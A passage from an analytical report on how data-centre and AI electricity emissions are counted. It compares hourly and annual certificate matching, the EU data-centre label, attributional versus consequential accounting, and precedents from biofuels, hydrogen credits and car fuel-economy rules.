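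The proposal kept both methods but added two conditions to the market-based one. Large organisations would have to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour. Certificates would also have to be deliverable, meaning that they come from a region whose plants could plausibly supply the site. Companies could no longer apply the grid average to unmatched electricity and would instead use a residual mix or, where none exists, a factor based on fossil plants.

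Another change let a company claim only its proportional share of clean power that all customers pay for, such as power from a dam built with public money. No one could buy the shares of customers who made no claim. If publicly funded dams supplied a tenth of the invented grid's power, the data centre could claim 12 GWh of it.

GHG Protocol also proposed more precise emission factors for the location-based method, including hourly ones. If the invented grid emits 200 grams per kilowatt-hour for eight hours of daylight and 350 for the other sixteen, a site with a steady load still emits 36,000 tonnes. If the operator moved 30 GWh of model training a year from night to day, an hourly calculation would give 31,500 tonnes, but an annual average would still give 36,000. Some respondents to the consultation said reports should reflect such shifts, while others doubted that they cut emissions much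 in practice.

The first argument for hourly matching is accuracy. Power stations generate electricity almost at the moment someone uses it, so a data centre can't run at midnight on solar power from noon unless a battery has stored it. GHG Protocol also argues that certificates that specify an hour and a region would be worth more when and where clean power is scarce, which would reward storage and plants that can run at night. It cites support from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. GHG Protocol concedes that some research finds annual matching effective and cheaper in certain settings, but it would have companies report the benefits of such purchases separately from their scope 2 totals.

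Several exceptions would limit the burden. Smaller organisations could keep matching annually. According to GHG Protocol's early analysis, this would exempt most companies that report to CDP, a large disclosure programme, while the rule would still cover the vast majority of electricity use. A company without hourly meter readings could spread its annual use evenly over the hours, which should suit data centres better than most buildings because servers run day and night. Long-term contracts signed under the old rules might keep their status.

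### Low support, for different reasons

The GHG Protocol's consultation on Scope 2 accounting ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Seventy percent of respondents expressed little or no support for hourly matching, according to *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026), an article for a Canadian group that helps companies buy clean power.

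That figure depends partly on who responded. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62 percent of respondents, and non-profit groups and academics 13 percent. Nellissery and Todea name Western Asia and Northern Africa as the exceptions to the low support, but GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) counts only five respondents from the first and three from the second. Non-profit groups and academics were also divided on hourly matching, so the opposition was not only about who would have to pay. The deliverability test had more support than opposition among governments, academics, non-profit groups, consultants and data providers.

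Many opponents argued that the market-based method records what a company buys, and that knowing who paid for the power doesn't require a physical link between plant and customer. They said the location-based method already reflects where the electricity is used. They also feared that stricter rules would drive companies out of the voluntary market and reduce funding for clean energy.

Others accepted the aim but doubted that companies could carry it out. Nellissery and Todea report that most respondents saw value in closer matching but worried mainly about hourly data, market readiness, administration and cost. The Canadian group's analysis found that hourly matching would raise the cost of power purchase agreements by 98 to 139 percent, depending on the sector. The group represents buyers, so its estimate needs checking against others. It also found that annual matching already covers 40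 percent of hours, and suggested interim targets between 40 and 100 percent. If 40 percent of the invented data centre's electricity were matched, it would report 28,800 tonnes, compared with zero under the present rules.

Respondents warned that smaller firms and tenants in leased buildings could struggle to get hourly data. This would affect the many AI developers who rent computing capacity.

Supporters of the change were also divided. Some wanted accurate accounts, while others wanted companies to back their claims by funding new clean power. Some in the second group thought the proposal was too weak because it would still accept certificates from old plants. The exemptions divided respondents further, because some saw them as a loophole and others as too little relief.

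Much of this disagreement is about what claim the figure is meant to support. If a company says only that it paid for 120 GWh of wind power in a year, it doesn't matter at what hour the power was generated. But if it says that its data centre runs on wind power or causes no emissions, the hour and the grid both matter, and annual certificates can't support the claim. Companies have benefited from leaving unclear which claim they are making. A regulator who needs the footprint of a site should use either the stricter test, which matches generation to consumption by hour and grid, or the location-based method.

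In July 2026 the Independent Standards Board, which oversees the revision, reviewed the responses. It asked the working group to develop several ways of reporting under the market-based method, to reflect the different views of how clean-energy purchases help. Nellissery and Todea don't expect another consultation before the second quarter of 2027, so GHG Protocol's earlier aim of publishing a revised standard in late 2027 looks optimistic.

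The board's decision affects lawmakers because disclosure programmes in Europe and California refer to GHG Protocol's definitions. The international IFRS standards, by contrast, require only the location-based figure. If the revised standard allows several market-based totals, a law that requires companies to report "scope 2 emissions" without naming a method could let them choose among those totals. The operator of the invented data centre could then report either zero or 24,000 tonnes under the same law.

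### What the EU loosened in its data-centre label

The database behind the EU's new data centre label calculates a renewable energy factor (REF), which is the renewable energy a site claims divided by the total energy it uses. Operators can claim power that is generated on site, bought through power purchase agreements (PPAs) or covered by separately bought guarantees of origin.

Under the Commission's 2024 regulation, operators add up the guarantees of origin they have bought and retired. The March 2026 draft would have changed that, but the July 2026 draft undid most of the change.

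| Condition on separately bought certificates | 2024 regulation | March 2026 draft | July 2026 draft, main indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of generation | None | Same 15 minutes as the consumption, where such certificates exist | None |
| Place of generation | None | Same bidding zone, where such certificates exist | A bidding zone interconnected with the site's own |
| Age of the plant | None | At most ten years before the reporting year | None |

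A bidding zone is an area with a single wholesale electricity price, often a whole country. The March conditions on time and place would have applied only in member states where sufficiently detailed certificates were available. Elsewhere, only the age limit would have applied. The European Commission also exempted long-term certificate contracts in place by 15 May 2026 from the age limit until they ended or came up for renewal.

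PPAs were entirely exempt from the time and place conditions. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) suggests that the Commission expected these contracts to lead to new plants. But a solar farm with a PPA still generates nothing at night. The Green Web Foundation (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet, welcomed the label's separation of PPAs from unbundled certificates and asked the Commission to treat the certificates in both alike. Elsewhere, it calls annual unbundled certificates an increasingly distrusted shortcut and the March version much more credible.

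The invented data centre shows how much the conditions matter. Say it gets 5 GWh from its own solar panels and 35 GWh through PPAs, and covers the other 80 GWh with guarantees of origin. Under the 2024 rules or the July draft's main indicator, its REF is 100 percent. If it is in a country with 15-minute certificates and only 30 of the 80 GWh meet the March conditions, its REF is

(5 + 35 + 30) ÷ 120 = 58 percent.

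Linklaters reports that the July draft kept the stricter test, but only as a separate indicator for new capacity. This indicator requires both time-matching and new plants, and appears on the label beside the looser one. The operator in the example would therefore report 100 percent under the main indicator even if its new-capacity figure were low.

Mereu, citing EUobserver, reports that the adopted version lets operators use annual certificates and does not require hourly or seasonal matching, which agrees with the July draft. But Mereu is wrong to suggest that certificates could earn a fossil-fuelled site a high rating. The grades depend only on PUE and WUE, so a site that runs on coal power at night could get an A for energy efficiency without buying any certificates. Buying certificates can raise the renewable share printed on the same label, which many readers may take as part of the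 grade.

### Who asked for the change

The Financial Times saw the revised draft before its release, and trade publications repeated its reporting. Itdaily reports that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services lobbied for looser rules, with support from the European Data Centre Association. CBINEWS's *欧盟放宽数据中心排放评级规则，行业游说似乎比减排更有效* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, reports that the Commission dropped the same-area condition at the request of companies and lobby groups, who argued that it would raise operating costs. Both publications rely on the Financial Times's reporting, so they aren't independent evidence.

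Electricity producers wanted much the same thing. In a July paper, Eurelectric asked the Commission not to limit the age of plants, not to confine purchases to one bidding zone and not to make hourly or 15-minute certificates compulsory. It argued that electricity from an old dam has the same climate benefit as electricity from a new one, and that an age limit would discriminate against existing hydro, nuclear and wind plants. It also argued that a single-zone rule would split the European market and leave fewer certificates to trade, and it objected to applying such rules to data centres when other industries don't face them. The draft that granted most of these requests appeared the same month, so the timing doesn't show how much influence the producers had.

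Eurelectric's members sell guarantees of origin, and the March conditions would have reduced the value of those from older plants. Its argument about age is still a good one for footprints, because the year a dam was built doesn't affect what it emits today. An age limit is useful only for encouraging new plants, so it fits poorly in a figure meant to show where a site's power came from. Time and place do matter for that figure, because they determine whether the plant could have supplied the site. The Commission could have dropped the age limit and kept the other two conditions.

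The objection about singling out data centres is weaker. Their demand is growing much faster than that of most industries, and the scheme already covers only data centres.

France's interest was in nuclear power. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission on 12 May asking it to include nuclear energy and hydropower in the label, according to Agence Europe. Itdaily describes the concession on nuclear energy as a way to reassure countries such as France. The July draft met part of his request by including separate indicators for nuclear energy, although Agence Europe lists nuclear among the forms of energy that a later review could take into account.

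So far the loose certificate rule affects only what a label displays. It would matter far more under the minimum standards the Commission is consulting on, which would require an REF of 100 percent by 2030. If annual certificates count towards that requirement, the hypothetical data centre could comply by buying 120,000 of them each year, even though its grid still gets three quarters of its power from coal and gas.

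The Commission could publish a location-based figure without asking operators for more data, because its database already holds each site's total energy use and location. Officials would only have to multiply the energy use by the grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. The public can't do this because each site's energy use stays confidential.

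## Should a rule count a share of the total or the change a decision causes?

Multiplying a site's electricity use by its grid's average emissions per unit of electricity assigns the site a share of existing emissions. Accounting based on certificates divides the same emissions among users by a different rule. Neither method measures how much total emissions will rise if a new data centre opens, and estimating that rise can lead an official to the opposite decision.

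Attributional accounting assigns each activity a share of existing burdens according to a rule, such as the grid average. Consequential accounting estimates how a decision changes total burdens. Ecometrica's *Consequential and Attributional Approaches to LCA* (2008), a guide for biofuel policy makers, warned that analysts who don't distinguish the two may apply the wrong one or mix both in a single assessment. According to 2.-0 LCA consultants' *Comparison of the GHG protocol with the ISO 14040 series*, ISO's life-cycle standards and GHG Protocol's product standard can each be read as attributional or consequential. The firm's *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* proposed a clause requiring every study to state which method it uses.

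### Shares add up and changes don't

The invented grid generates 1,200 GWh a year and emits 360,000 tonnes, an average of 300 grams per kilowatt-hour. If every customer reports its electricity use times 300 grams, the reports add up to the grid's total emissions. LCA scholars call the requirement that shares add up to the total the 100 percent rule, though *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* lists it among the points they still debate.

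One more kilowatt-hour of demand causes a different amount of emissions. Grid operators generally run the cheapest plants first, so wind, solar and nuclear plants are already generating what they can, and a plant with spare capacity, often one that burns coal or gas, meets the extra demand. If that plant emits 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, that is the grid's marginal emissions rate. Multiplying it by all 1,200 GWh gives 540,000 tonnes, 50% more than the grid emits.

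Brander, Burrit and Christ (2019) show the same thing in *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* with a market of 45 units. The last supplier to start producing emits 10 kg per unit. Applying that rate to the whole market gives 450 kg, but the suppliers together emit 315 kg. They add that choosing the cleanest supplier makes no difference to total emissions if it already sells all it can produce. If a data centre contracts with an old dam, the dam's former customers move to other plants, and total emissions rise by whatever the marginal plant emits.

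The same reasoning applies to certificates bought without the power. In *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market*, Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein (2014) modelled the returns of American wind developers and concluded that voluntary certificate sales were unlikely to have changed their investment decisions. A €1 certificate adds little to the revenue from a megawatt-hour that might sell for €50.

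A consequential estimate needs a counterfactual, a description of what would have happened without the decision. No meter can record this, so the estimate always depends on a model or an assumption, even if only the assumption that the rest of the grid would have stayed the same.

### Two sites, two answers

Suppose the invented data centre, which draws 120 GWh a year, can connect to grid A, described above, or grid B. Grid B burns a lot of coal, so its average is 500 grams, but its wind farms can often generate more than the local lines can carry. Its operators then curtail them (order them to generate less). A new customer near the wind farms can use power that would otherwise be lost. If curtailed wind covers the extra demand in three quarters of the hours, and gas plants emitting 400 grams cover the rest, the marginal rate is 100 grams.

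| | Grid A | Grid B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 300 g per kWh | 500 g per kWh | A |
| Attributional share | 36,000 tonnes | 60,000 tonnes | A, by 24,000 tonnes |
| Marginal rate | 450 g per kWh | 100 g per kWh | B |
| Consequential estimate | 54,000 tonnes | 12,000 tonnes | B, by 42,000 tonnes |

An official who compared averages would send the data centre to grid A, where it would cause 42,000 more tonnes of emissions a year than on grid B.

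Once the data centre joins grid A, the grid emits 414,000 tonnes for 1,320 GWh, and its average rises to 314 grams per kWh. The data centre reports 37,600 tonnes. The other 16,400 tonnes it caused are spread across the other customers' accounts, though those customers changed nothing. If grid B is the same size, a data centre there reports 55,600 tonnes but causes only 12,000, and the other customers' reported emissions fall by 43,600.

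California rates transport fuels by their life-cycle emissions per megajoule, and its *Carbon Intensity Lookup Table for Gasoline and Fuels that Substitute for Gasoline* (2012) included both an average and a marginal rate for electricity. The rate for the state's average mix was 124.10 grams per megajoule, or about 447 per kilowatt-hour. The rate for the marginal mix of natural gas and renewables was 104.71, or about 377. Using the marginal rate instead of the average lowered the rated emissions of an electric vehicle's fuel by 16 percent.

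### Today's power station and the next one built

The marginal rates in the example are short-run rates. They assume a fixed set of power stations and depend on which one runs harder to meet the extra demand. A long-run marginal rate also includes the plants that companies build, or keep open, because the demand lasts. An operator choosing what hour to run a training job needs the short-run rate. A data centre building lasts about twenty years, so the long-run rate matters more for deciding where to put it.

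The two can disagree even about which site is better. Say that grid A's utility would need three years to build new plants for the data centre, with wind supplying 60 percent of its electricity and gas the rest. The rate would then fall from 450 to 160 grams. On grid B, a new power line will open in three years and carry the surplus wind to a distant city. After that, extra demand near the wind farms would fall mostly on gas, at 300 grams. Over twenty years the data centre would cause

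grid A: 120 GWh × (3 × 450 g + 17 × 160 g) = 488,400 tonnes

grid B: 120 GWh × (3 × 100 g + 17 × 300 g) = 648,000 tonnes.

Grid A is now the better site, which matches the comparison of averages only by luck. If the power line opened in ten years instead of three, grid B would again be the better site. Short-run rates have the advantage that analysts can estimate them from records of which plants responded when demand changed. Long-run rates require forecasts of investment, which depends on planning decisions, fuel prices and sometimes election results.

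### The quarrel among life-cycle scholars

Researchers have argued about this since at least 1993, when Bo Weidema complained that the published guidance for LCA neglected markets. The dispute sharpened in 2014, when Richard Plevin, Mark Delucchi and Felix Creutzig argued that attributional LCA misleads policy makers who use it to estimate climate benefits. Policy makers need to know the total change a decision causes, and attributional LCA doesn't estimate that. Biofuel studies, for example, often compared the footprint of ethanol with that of petrol and presented the difference as the amount a switch would save.

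Several replies followed, and Brander and colleagues summarise the two main objections. Dale and Kim, and separately Suh and Yang, argued that the economic models behind consequential studies may predict market responses badly. In *The Use of Life Cycle Assessment* (2014), Brandão, Clift and colleagues defended attributional LCA for product labels and checking compliance with regulations.

The original critics had accepted from the start that attributional methods could help to allocate responsibility for harm, and they wrote in *Response to "On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA"* (Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig, 2014) that "we do not argue against all uses" of the method. They complained in *Response to Comments on "Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment"* (Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig, 2014) that many of the criticisms addressed things their article hadn't discussed. They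 didn't change their position on uncertainty. They argued that if a model gives a wide range, the range is what we know about the decision, and a policy maker should prefer options that come out well in every plausible scenario.

That advice works for some siting decisions. If grid A's marginal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 350 to 500 grams and grid B's anywhere from 50 to 300, B is better in every case, so a precise figure is unnecessary. In the twenty-year example, the plausible ranges overlap, so the estimates don't show which option would emit less, and using a precise average would hide that uncertainty.

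In 2018, Weidema and colleagues argued that firms are responsible for the consequences they can change, so a responsible firm needs the consequential method and may treat the attributional one as optional. Brander and colleagues replied that consequential results can't add up to a total, so nobody can use them to divide a carbon budget among firms. Drawing on moral philosophy, they added that a consequential account covers the effects of a decision, but a firm has endless possible decisions, including everything it could do but doesn't. They also noted that people hold parents responsible for their children without citing any particular decision, and that a firm may have a similar duty towards its supply chain.

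One proposed solution is to use both methods in order. For example, a food company adds up the impacts of its supply chain, finds that its fish come from destructive bottom trawling, and sets a target to halve the damage. Switching to farmed fish would cut the trawling damage in its account to zero. But when the company estimates the consequences of switching, it finds that competitors would buy the trawled fish and the seabed would suffer the same damage. So the company instead pays for better nets on the trawler.

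Brander and colleagues are more convincing about responsibility, and Plevin's side is more convincing about decisions. The objection that market models are unreliable has most troubled regulators, who have had to put such models into law.

### Crop biofuels and the land cleared elsewhere

When a distillery buys corn to make fuel, the price of corn rises. Farmers respond by planting more of it, often in place of soybeans, so the price of soybeans rises too. The higher prices lead farmers elsewhere, perhaps on another continent, to plough up pasture or forest, which releases carbon from the soil and vegetation. Analysts call this indirect land-use change. An attributional footprint of the distillery's own supply chain would not include it.

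Searchinger and colleagues made the issue famous in 2008 when they estimated that American corn ethanol nearly doubled emissions over its first thirty years compared with petrol, and would need about 167 years to break even, according to Resources for the Future's *Indirect Land-Use Change*. California adopted a fuel standard the next year that counted emissions from indirect land-use change. Producers wanted these emissions left out until the science improved, but the California Air Resources Board's *Detailed Analysis for Indirect Land Use Change* explains that this would have assumed they were zero and let fuels about as bad as petrol count as low-carbon.

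The agency revised its values in 2015, after a review by a thirty-member expert group and a long list of changes to its model.

| Fuel | Value in California's 2012 table (g CO2e per megajoule) | 2015 value |
|---|---|---|
| Corn ethanol | 30 | 19.8 |
| Sugarcane ethanol | 46 | 11.8 |
| Soybean biodiesel | 62 | 29.1 |
| Palm biodiesel | None | 71.4 |

Sugarcane ethanol had a worse land-use value than corn ethanol before the revision and a better one after it. The size of the land-use value also decided whether some fuels were worth supporting. In the 2012 table, average Midwestern corn ethanol had direct emissions of 69.40 grams, 30 percent less than petrol's 99.18. Adding 30 grams for land use brought it to 99.40, slightly worse than petrol. With the 2015 land-use value and the same direct emissions, it would be 10 percent better than petrol.

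The California agency ran its model thirty times for corn ethanol and averaged the results, which ranged from 10.6 to 34.3 grams. Much of the spread came from the assumption about how much farmers raise yields when crop prices rise. Farmers need much more land if a 10 percent price rise increases yields by 0.5 percent than if it increases them by 3.5 percent. Changing this assumption alone from its lowest setting to its highest cut the result from 28.1 to 12.1 grams. The agency's staff concluded that the true response was probably small, and an outside expert put it between small and zero, but the staff included the higher settings to reflect other studies and the expert group's advice. The six runs with the smallest response average 28.7 grams, close to the old value of 30.

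The model predicted that ethanol would reduce American corn exports, yet exports had held steady. The staff answered that the model predicted lower exports than there would have been without ethanol, and that growing demand from China had masked the effect. They were right about what the model meant, but trade statistics couldn't show whether the prediction was correct, because they don't record what exports would have been without ethanol.

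Other estimates differ by more. *Request for Correction of Information* (2016), which asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to update its biofuel figures, contrasted the agency's original value of over 30 grams with a range of 4 to 10 from a model at Argonne National Laboratory. Growth Energy's *Comments in Response to California Biofuels Land Use Change Public Forum* cites a 2021 review that put the figure at 3.9 grams. Growth Energy represents ethanol producers, who benefit from lower estimates. In June 2023 the EPA published a comparison of five models run on the same scenarios to find out why they disagree. The California Air Resources Board's *LCFS Land Use Change Assessment* still lists the state's 2015 model as the current version.

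Congress then excluded emissions from indirect land-use change from the calculation of the federal tax credit for clean transport fuel. The credit shrinks as a fuel's emissions rise and disappears at 50 kg of CO2e per million British thermal units (about 1,055 megajoules). IRS's *Section 45Z Clean Fuel Production Credit; Emissions Rates* (2026) explains that the exclusion applies to fuel produced after 2025. Under this rule, a hypothetical fuel with direct emissions of 30 kg could still earn a credit, even if counting its indirect land-use emissions would add 20 kg or more and eliminate it.

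| Land-use estimate | Total (kg per million BTU) | Share of the full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded by law | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| Argonne, 4 to 10 g per megajoule | 34.2 to 40.6 | 0.3 to 0.2 |
| California, 19.8 g per megajoule | 50.9 | None |

Excluding land use counts its emissions as zero, which is lower than even the ethanol industry's preferred estimate. The argument for excluding it is that an agency shouldn't tax a farmer in Iowa based on a model's estimate for a pasture in Brazil. The biofuel precedent suggests that regulators of data centres can put a causal estimate into law, but that firms will contest it for as long as money depends on it, and a legislature may remove it. California at least set one value for each fuel. If it had let each producer run its own model, it would have had to dispute the estimates with each of them.

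### Hydrogen and the use of hours as a proxy

The US tax credit for clean hydrogen, created in 2022, raised the same problem for electricity. An electrolyser, which makes hydrogen from water, uses around 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen. The full credit, worth up to $3 a kilogram, requires life-cycle emissions below 0.45 kg of CO2e per kilogram, so the electricity must cause less than about 9 grams per kilowatt-hour. At grid A's marginal rate, making a kilogram of hydrogen would cause 22.5 kg of CO2e, more than double the roughly 10 kg from the usual method, which uses natural gas.

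The law borrowed a definition of life-cycle emissions from the Clean Air Act that includes significant indirect emissions, so the Treasury couldn't rely on a producer's certificates alone. Its final rule of January 2025 set conditions on the certificates rather than modelling each electrolyser's effect on its grid. The clean power must come from the same region and, with some exceptions, from a plant that began operating no more than three years before the hydrogen plant. From 2030 the power must also be generated in the same hour as the electrolyser uses it. Until then, matching over the year is enough. When all three conditions are met, the Treasury assumes that other power stations run much as they would have without the electrolyser.

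The best-known evidence for the hourly condition is Ricks, Xu and Jenkins (2023), *Minimizing emissions from grid-based hydrogen production in the United States*. They modelled how the western US grid would develop to 2030, including which plants companies would build. They found that without strict conditions, subsidised hydrogen could cause more emissions than hydrogen from natural gas. Hourly matching with new, deliverable clean power cut emissions to the level of an electrolyser running only on its own clean plant, at an extra cost of less than $1 a kilogram. Some indirect emissions remained because hydrogen producers still competed with other buyers for good wind and solar sites.

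Giovanniello, Cybulsky and colleagues (2024) modelled Texas and Florida in *The influence of additionality and time-matching requirements on the emissions from grid-connected hydrogen production*. They traced much of the disagreement among such studies to an assumption about whether wind and solar farms built for hydrogen compete with farms built for the grid. If the hydrogen farms replace farms that companies would have built for the grid anyway, annual matching leads to high emissions. If they are built in addition to those farms, annual matching can keep emissions low, and the hourly rule adds cost for little benefit. The researchers saw a case for starting with annual matching and tightening it later, which is roughly what the Treasury did.

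The second assumption is generous where developers already wait years for grid connections, since a wind farm built for hydrogen may take another project's place in the queue. It is more plausible where other policies fix how much clean power the grid will get. The same dispute has arisen in the revision of the GHG Protocol's scope 2 rules. The board has put a consequential "Marginal Impact Method" out to consultation separately from scope 2, according to WattTime's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision*.

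The hydrogen rule is still in force, and the IRS relied on parts of it in its September 2026 notice on fuel credits. But in July 2025 Congress changed the deadline for claiming the credit, so plants must now begin construction before 2028 instead of before 2033. Nobody has yet had to comply with the hourly condition.

An inspector can check the conditions against meter readings and the date on a plant's operating permit, which is a clear advantage over a modelled figure. But the conditions do not measure a change in emissions, and a producer that meets all of them may still have caused some emissions.

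### What a new data centre sets in motion

The causal link is clearest when a developer builds gas turbines for its own data centre. Without the data centre the turbines wouldn't exist, so attributional and consequential accounts give nearly the same answer, about 48,000 tonnes a year for 120 GWh at 400 grams per kWh. If a utility builds the same turbines to serve the whole region, total emissions stay the same, but the data centre's attributional share shrinks because the emissions are spread across all customers.

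Emissions from delayed coal closures are harder to assign to individual data centres. Suppose a utility planned to close a coal plant that emits 1.2 million tonnes a year but keeps it open because ten data centres have applied to connect, when nine would have been enough. Each operator can truthfully say that the plant would have stayed open without its site. A consequential study of any one site would therefore count none of the plant's emissions, though the ten sites together caused 1.2 million tonnes a year. A regulator has to study the group to find the effect, then divide it among the sites by some rule, which is an attributional step.

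The utility may have wanted to keep the plant anyway, for winter peaks or because it earns a return on it, and "AI demand" is a convenient reason to give the public. An official could ask for the utility's plans from before the applications arrived, which are the closest thing to a record of what it would have done without them.

New demand also raises electricity prices, at least until suppliers catch up, and higher prices lead other customers to use less. If the data centre's 120 GWh on grid A leads others to cut 12 GWh, generation rises by only 108 GWh and emissions by 48,600 tonnes instead of 54,000. A full consequential study would credit the data centre with the difference. But some of that 12 GWh may come from households heating fewer rooms, or from a factory moving its production and emissions to another country. The biofuel models had a similar problem, because they predicted that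 higher crop prices would lead people to eat less, which reduces the land needed and makes the fuel look better. California's staff left that question for later revisions. A regulator who includes price effects when assessing data centres should list them separately, so that cutbacks by customers facing higher bills aren't mistaken for efficiency.

### Rebound and avoided emissions

A rebound occurs when efficiency makes something cheaper or better and people use more of it. Suppose an assistant answers a billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each, using 240 megawatt-hours, and a new model halves the energy per prompt. If use stays the same, the company saves 120 megawatt-hours a day. If use rises to 1.5 billion prompts, total consumption is 180 megawatt-hours and the saving is half what was expected. At 2.5 billion prompts, consumption is 300 megawatt-hours, more than before. The attributional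 figure is 0.12 Wh per prompt in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether total consumption fell or rose.

Estimating the rebound also requires a counterfactual, because use might have grown without the cheaper model. A company could learn something about the rebound from its own records by comparing customers who got the cheaper model first with those who got it later. The distinction hardly matters to a grid planner, because the total energy use reported each year includes the rebound, whatever caused it.

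Companies also claim credit for emissions that AI prevents elsewhere. These claims are consequential, so including them in an attributional footprint mixes the two methods. *The use of substitution in attributional life cycle assessment* argues that an attributional account should include only actual physical burdens, with no credit for avoided ones. A company that subtracted avoided emissions from its footprint could report a negative number while still emitting greenhouse gases.

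If a haulage firm uses an AI system to plan routes and its lorries then emit 10,000 tonnes less a year, that reduction already appears in the firm's scope 1 emissions. If the software company and the data centre that hosts the system each claim it too, the reported savings add up to 30,000 tonnes. The AI may have caused a much smaller reduction. If the firm would otherwise have bought ordinary route-planning software that saved 8,000 tonnes, the AI saved only an extra 2,000. If cheaper deliveries then bring in orders that add 500 tonnes, the net saving is 1,500.

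The firm making the claim usually picks the counterfactual, and it has an incentive to pick one with high emissions. The IRS faced this problem with tax credits for fuel made from manure. A farm can earn a larger credit if its earlier handling of manure released more methane, because the fuel is then counted as avoiding more emissions. The IRS saw that a new farm, with no earlier practice, might start with the method that releases the most methane to inflate its credit, so it has withheld farm-specific baselines from farms that open after 8 September 2026. An AI company that chooses its own "without AI" scenario has the same opportunity to inflate its claimed savings.

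The count should also include uses of AI that raise emissions, such as finding more oil. Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, found that the EU's AI Act doesn't address emissions from AI applications, and proposed reading the Act's mandatory risk assessments to cover the environment. These effects fit better in a risk assessment than in a footprint, because an assessment can describe a range of outcomes instead of a single number to subtract. Firms that want to report a saving could follow the "gross-net" approach that Brander and colleagues describe, and report the full footprint beside the adjusted total.

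### Which method for which task

| Task | Method | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reports by sites and companies | Attributional, at the grid average | Shares can add up to the total, and inspectors can check the electricity against a meter |
| Sector totals, caps and targets | Attributional | A budget can only be divided into shares that sum to it |
| Comparing two AI models | Attributional, with the same boundary for both | Buyers need like for like |
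| Choosing when to run flexible work | Short-run marginal rate | The power stations are already there |
| Approving a large new site | Long-run marginal rate, as a range | The site may change what utilities build |
| Designing a subsidy or an exemption | Consequential study by the regulator, turned into conditions firms can meet | Each firm's own model would favour that firm |

The first three tasks recur every year and involve thousands of firms, so the figure has to be easy to produce and hard to dispute. Approvals of large sites are rare, so an official can base each decision on its own study, or on a single regional study where many developers have applied at once. The regulator or the grid operator should produce the study, at the applicants' expense if necessary.

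Brander and colleagues' sequence carries over to data centres fairly directly. Suppose the invented data centre already runs on grid B and its owner has promised to cut reported emissions by 40 percent. Moving to grid A would meet that target exactly, cutting the reported figure from 60,000 tonnes to 36,000. But in the short run the move would add 54,000 tonnes on grid A and save only 12,000 on grid B, and the curtailed wind farms would stand idle again.

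## How have firms in other industries used boundaries to look better?

A company can meet a climate target by moving a data centre to a grid with a lower average carbon intensity, while raising total emissions. Companies in older industries have improved their reported figures in similar ways, and in several cases researchers have measured how much of the improvement was real.

A firm can look better under a rule through real improvement, lawful adjustment or fraud. Real improvement reduces the burden the rule exists to limit. Lawful adjustment improves the measured figure but leaves the burden unchanged or makes it worse. Fraud means false reporting or secretly breaking the rule. Economists often call lawful adjustment "gaming", which suggests a deliberate trick, but sometimes firms are only responding to the incentives a badly drawn rule creates. In the best-documented cases, firms used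 different parts of the boundary.

| Part of the boundary | Rule | What firms did | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars | Made some cars heavier | Lawful adjustment |
| Test conditions | The EU limits cars' CO2 as measured in a laboratory | Tuned cars and tests to the laboratory | Mostly lawful adjustment, some real improvement |
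| Unit | US food labels round small amounts of trans fat per serving to zero | Sold foods containing trans fat as "0 g" | Lawful, alongside large real improvement |
| Entity | US companies could leave partnerships with 3 percent outside equity off their books | Enron moved debts and losses into partnerships | Broken rules and fraud |
| Place | California prices emissions from plants in the state | Some firms moved production to other states | Lawful adjustment |
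| Stage | Carbon markets count burning wood as zero | Power stations switched from coal to wood | Lawful, and subsidised |

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy standards set a target for each car according to its weight, and each carmaker's average has to reach the average of its cars' targets. Weight works like the denominator of a ratio, because the rule judges fuel use against it. For years the targets fell in steps as weight rose, so a car just under 1,520 kg had to travel 13 kilometres on a litre of fuel, while a car of exactly 1,520 kg had to travel only 10.5. A carmaker whose model was slightly too light for the easier target could add weight instead of improving the engine.

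Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied the 1,100 to 1,700 car versions on sale in Japan each year from 2001 to 2013. They sorted the cars into 10 kg weight bands and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the steps to estimate how many cars each band would contain without the rule. At 1,520 kg, they found 3.75 times as many versions as the curve predicted. Across the market, they estimated that carmakers had made about 10 percent of models heavier, by 110 kg on average. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that no car moved up by more than one step.

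Demand for bigger cars might explain why the average model gained 236 kg over the period, but it can't explain the clusters, because no buyer has a reason to prefer 1,520 kg to 1,500 kg. When the government moved the rule's weight steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights. Short of internal company documents, this is about the strongest evidence there could be that firms were responding to a rule. But that response accounts for little of the general growth in weight, since adding 110 kg to a tenth of models raises the average by only 11 kg.

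The extra weight was legal but worked against the purpose of the rule, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more likely to kill people outside them. Ito and Sallee estimate the cost of those deaths at about $2,000 for each altered car, or $1 billion a year, valuing a life at $9.3 million. The total is a rough estimate that uses accident risks from other research.

Japan's standards for 2030 replace the steps with a smooth curve. This removes the reward for landing exactly on a threshold, but each extra kilogram still makes the target a little easier. A single target for all cars, with tradable credits, worked best in Ito and Sallee's simulations, because makers of large cars can comply by buying credits instead of adding weight. Where firms can't trade, weight-based targets did better than a single target, which imposes very unequal costs. Adjusting a target for circumstances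 can therefore be worthwhile even if some firms exploit it. A data-centre operator that moves fans into its racks to increase IT energy is doing what Japanese carmakers did when they added weight, at a lower cost.

### Europe's laboratory and Europe's roads

In 2007 the EU announced limits on the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars. It adopted them in 2009 and began to enforce them in 2012. No carmaker met the limits when they were announced, and those that left their fleets unchanged would have faced fines averaging €1,250 a car. Officials relied on a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle, in which a driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds.

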